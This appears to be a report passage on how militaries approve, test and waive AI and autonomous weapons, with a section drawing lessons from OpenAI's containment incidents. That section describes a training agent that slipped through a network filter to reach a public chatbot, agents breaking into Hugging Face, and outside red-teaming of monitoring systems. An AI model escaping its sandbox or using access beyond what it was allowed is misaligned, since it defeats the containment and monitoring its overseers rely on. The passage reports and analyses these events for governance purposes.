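The White House ordered the Pentagon in a June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS. The deadline was 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The Pentagon could use the annual reviews to add new kinds of attack to the required tests, but the reviews also give every defence secretary a regular chance to weaken the rule.

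The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to make the review a legal requirement, which would remove that option. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the proposal, which is part of the committee's draft authorization act for 2027. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. AI could never make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, so the wait for that use would be permanent. The ban would not cover choosing targets for nuclear weapons.

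The committee would make the Pentagon's independent testing office responsible for showing that these weapons work against enemies who adapt. According to Liang, the administration's 2027 request would cut that office's budget by two thirds. If Congress passed the rule and accepted the cut, weapons might wait mainly because the office had too few staff to test them. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer of 2026, Liang considered the Senate text's chances uncertain.

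Britain's rules cover more kinds of system. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, applies to AI throughout defence, so it can cover a reconnaissance drone or an intelligence summariser as well as a weapon. The amount of scrutiny depends on the risk, and defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for their use of AI. Because officials have no simple definition to apply, this approach relies more heavily on them to judge the risk honestly.

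Governments can also single out some systems for faster approval. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Hegseth issued a corrected version of a memorandum meant to speed up the approval of weapons that shoot down drones. The case for haste is strong when drones are already attacking bases. But if an enemy can trick a counter-drone weapon into firing at friendly aircraft, the weapon still needs to be tested for that weakness.

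### A company that stopped and restarted

OpenAI recently stopped its most advanced work to secure it, then resumed. On 20 September 2026, one of its AI agents was doing a search task in training and was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a computer can look up, and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

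OpenAI had written down beforehand why it considered the training safe. Its argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption proved false, managers had a definite reason to stop. Before training could restart, they required engineers to confirm that they had closed the gap and red teams to attack the system again.

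Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had tightened its controls and barred internet access while training its most advanced models. It also began a campaign to find other ways a model could escape. In the earlier example, an 11-day delay would cost less than $4 million, so it would pay for itself if it reduced the probability of a successful attack by one percentage point.

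OpenAI had learned from a longer interruption that summer, which came after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in one type of training for the company's newest models. Engineers then examined workloads one at a time and let each resume when it met the new standard, giving priority to safety research. In mid-August the largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the changes had caused "great cost and delays", without giving a total. Monitoring permanently adds to the computing required, by an estimated 20 per cent or so of what the monitored work uses, according to OpenAI.

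An armed force could copy the written assumptions, the restart conditions and the gradual return to work. For a drone, one assumption might be that nobody outside the programme can alter its updates. If an intruder altered one, commanders would stop installing updates until engineers had closed the intruder's route and a red team had tried it again.

Other parts of the case apply less well to a military. OpenAI was containing its own model, whereas a military also has to keep out an enemy who may attack during the pause. The company was delaying development, so nobody in combat lost a weapon. It also controls the computers involved, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds. A ministry can't do that to a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed. OpenAI's example is therefore most useful for military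 laboratories and software that runs in data centres.

OpenAI also decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing advanced training, and accepts that these cannot yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. On 22 October 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in "Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems". METR says they tested the monitoring as it stood in July, so the report doesn't show that the company restarted too early. It does show that outsiders can find weaknesses a developer has missed, which is a good reason to have somebody else check the conditions for a restart.

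### Gaming, false confidence and waivers

Any threshold gives managers a reason to stay just below it. A programme could avoid the senior review by adding a button for an operator to approve each target, even if the operator has two seconds to press it and no independent information. The directive closes one such loophole by stating that selecting a general class, such as a model of tank, does not count as selecting a specific target. Before development and again before fielding, officials also have to record why a weapon is exempt. An outside office could check a random sample of those records, and it should examine how operators use the weapon in exercises as well as the written design.

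Passing a test is also limited evidence of security. If a red team attacks a drone 30 times and fails every time, the true success rate of those attacks could still be as high as about 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 300 failures, the upper limit would be about 1 per cent. Neither figure covers attacks the team didn't think of. If tests in the first example lowered the probability only from 0.30 to 0.20, the longest justified wait would be four months instead of eight. Poor tests are therefore a reason to improve the testing before asking anyone to wait longer for it.

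Some systems will have to go ahead without waiting. Under Directive 3000.09, any of the four senior officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive's separate testing requirements still apply. The U.S. Department of Defense set no time limit on waivers and did not define urgency.

Congress has since required the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any such waiver within 30 days, giving the reason for it, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last, according to AGORA's summary of the law. This makes a long series of waivers harder to hide from legislators, though a weapon may already be in combat by the time they hear of its waiver. The law does not require the Pentagon to publish the number of waivers, so outsiders may not notice if waivers become routine.

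A better waiver would expire after perhaps 90 days unless the deputy secretary signed it again. Testing would continue while the waiver was in force, and the first units to receive the system would keep a way to work without it. The deputy secretary would also have to state the expected benefit and the possible loss. These terms would let soldiers have an urgently needed weapon without letting its developers abandon the test. They would still depend on the deputy secretary being willing to withdraw a weapon that troops had come to like.

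### Can continuous approval shorten the wait?

If officials have to approve every new version of a model from scratch, a drone that receives an update every two weeks will spend most of its life waiting for approval. Under continuous approval, officials instead approve the process that produces the updates. Each new version then goes through a fixed set of automatic tests, and units receive it if it passes. People review the process periodically and step in when a test fails or the system changes significantly.

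Directive 3000.09 already allows for making only some systems wait. After a weapon's first operational tests, its developers should use automated tools wherever feasible to check that changes have not damaged critical safety features. Any new behaviour a change creates needs its own tests, and a more fundamental change may require retesting the whole system. A small correction to a drone's map software could therefore be released overnight, while a version that can choose its own targets would have to wait for new tests.

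The Pentagon's September 2026 instruction on software takes a similar approach. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that parts of the department must confirm that an AI tool meets its performance benchmarks before deployment and keep monitoring those benchmarks while people use the tool. Developers must record which models, versions and important datasets they used to write or test software. Like supplier records, these records would help engineers trace a backdoor.

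The instruction also limits how far automation can go. Code written by AI has to pass the same reviews and security tests as code written by people, and a human must approve any AI-written change to a function that is critical to safety or security. If AI tools propose 200 such changes a week and one reviewer can properly examine 40, a programme needs five reviewers to keep the queue from growing. A manager could shorten the queue by asking each reviewer to approve more changes, but reviewers would soon be approving changes they had not properly examined.

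Code review also can't reveal most weaknesses in a trained model, so its automatic tests have to be attacks. A programme could keep every printed panel, decoy and hidden instruction that has fooled its system and try them all on each new version. This would catch old weaknesses that return after retraining. Red teams would still have to invent new attacks and add them to the collection, perhaps every few months.

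Automatic approval can also let mistakes through faster. Suppose one update in 50 introduces a serious weakness and the automatic tests catch 80 per cent of them. With 26 updates a year, about one weakness would reach the troops every ten years. With six updates a year and a slower human review that catches 95 per cent, about one would reach them every 170 years, but units would wait up to two months for each repair. The faster process is better for a drone whose enemy changes tactics every fortnight, but the slower one may be worth the wait for a weapon that attacks without human approval.
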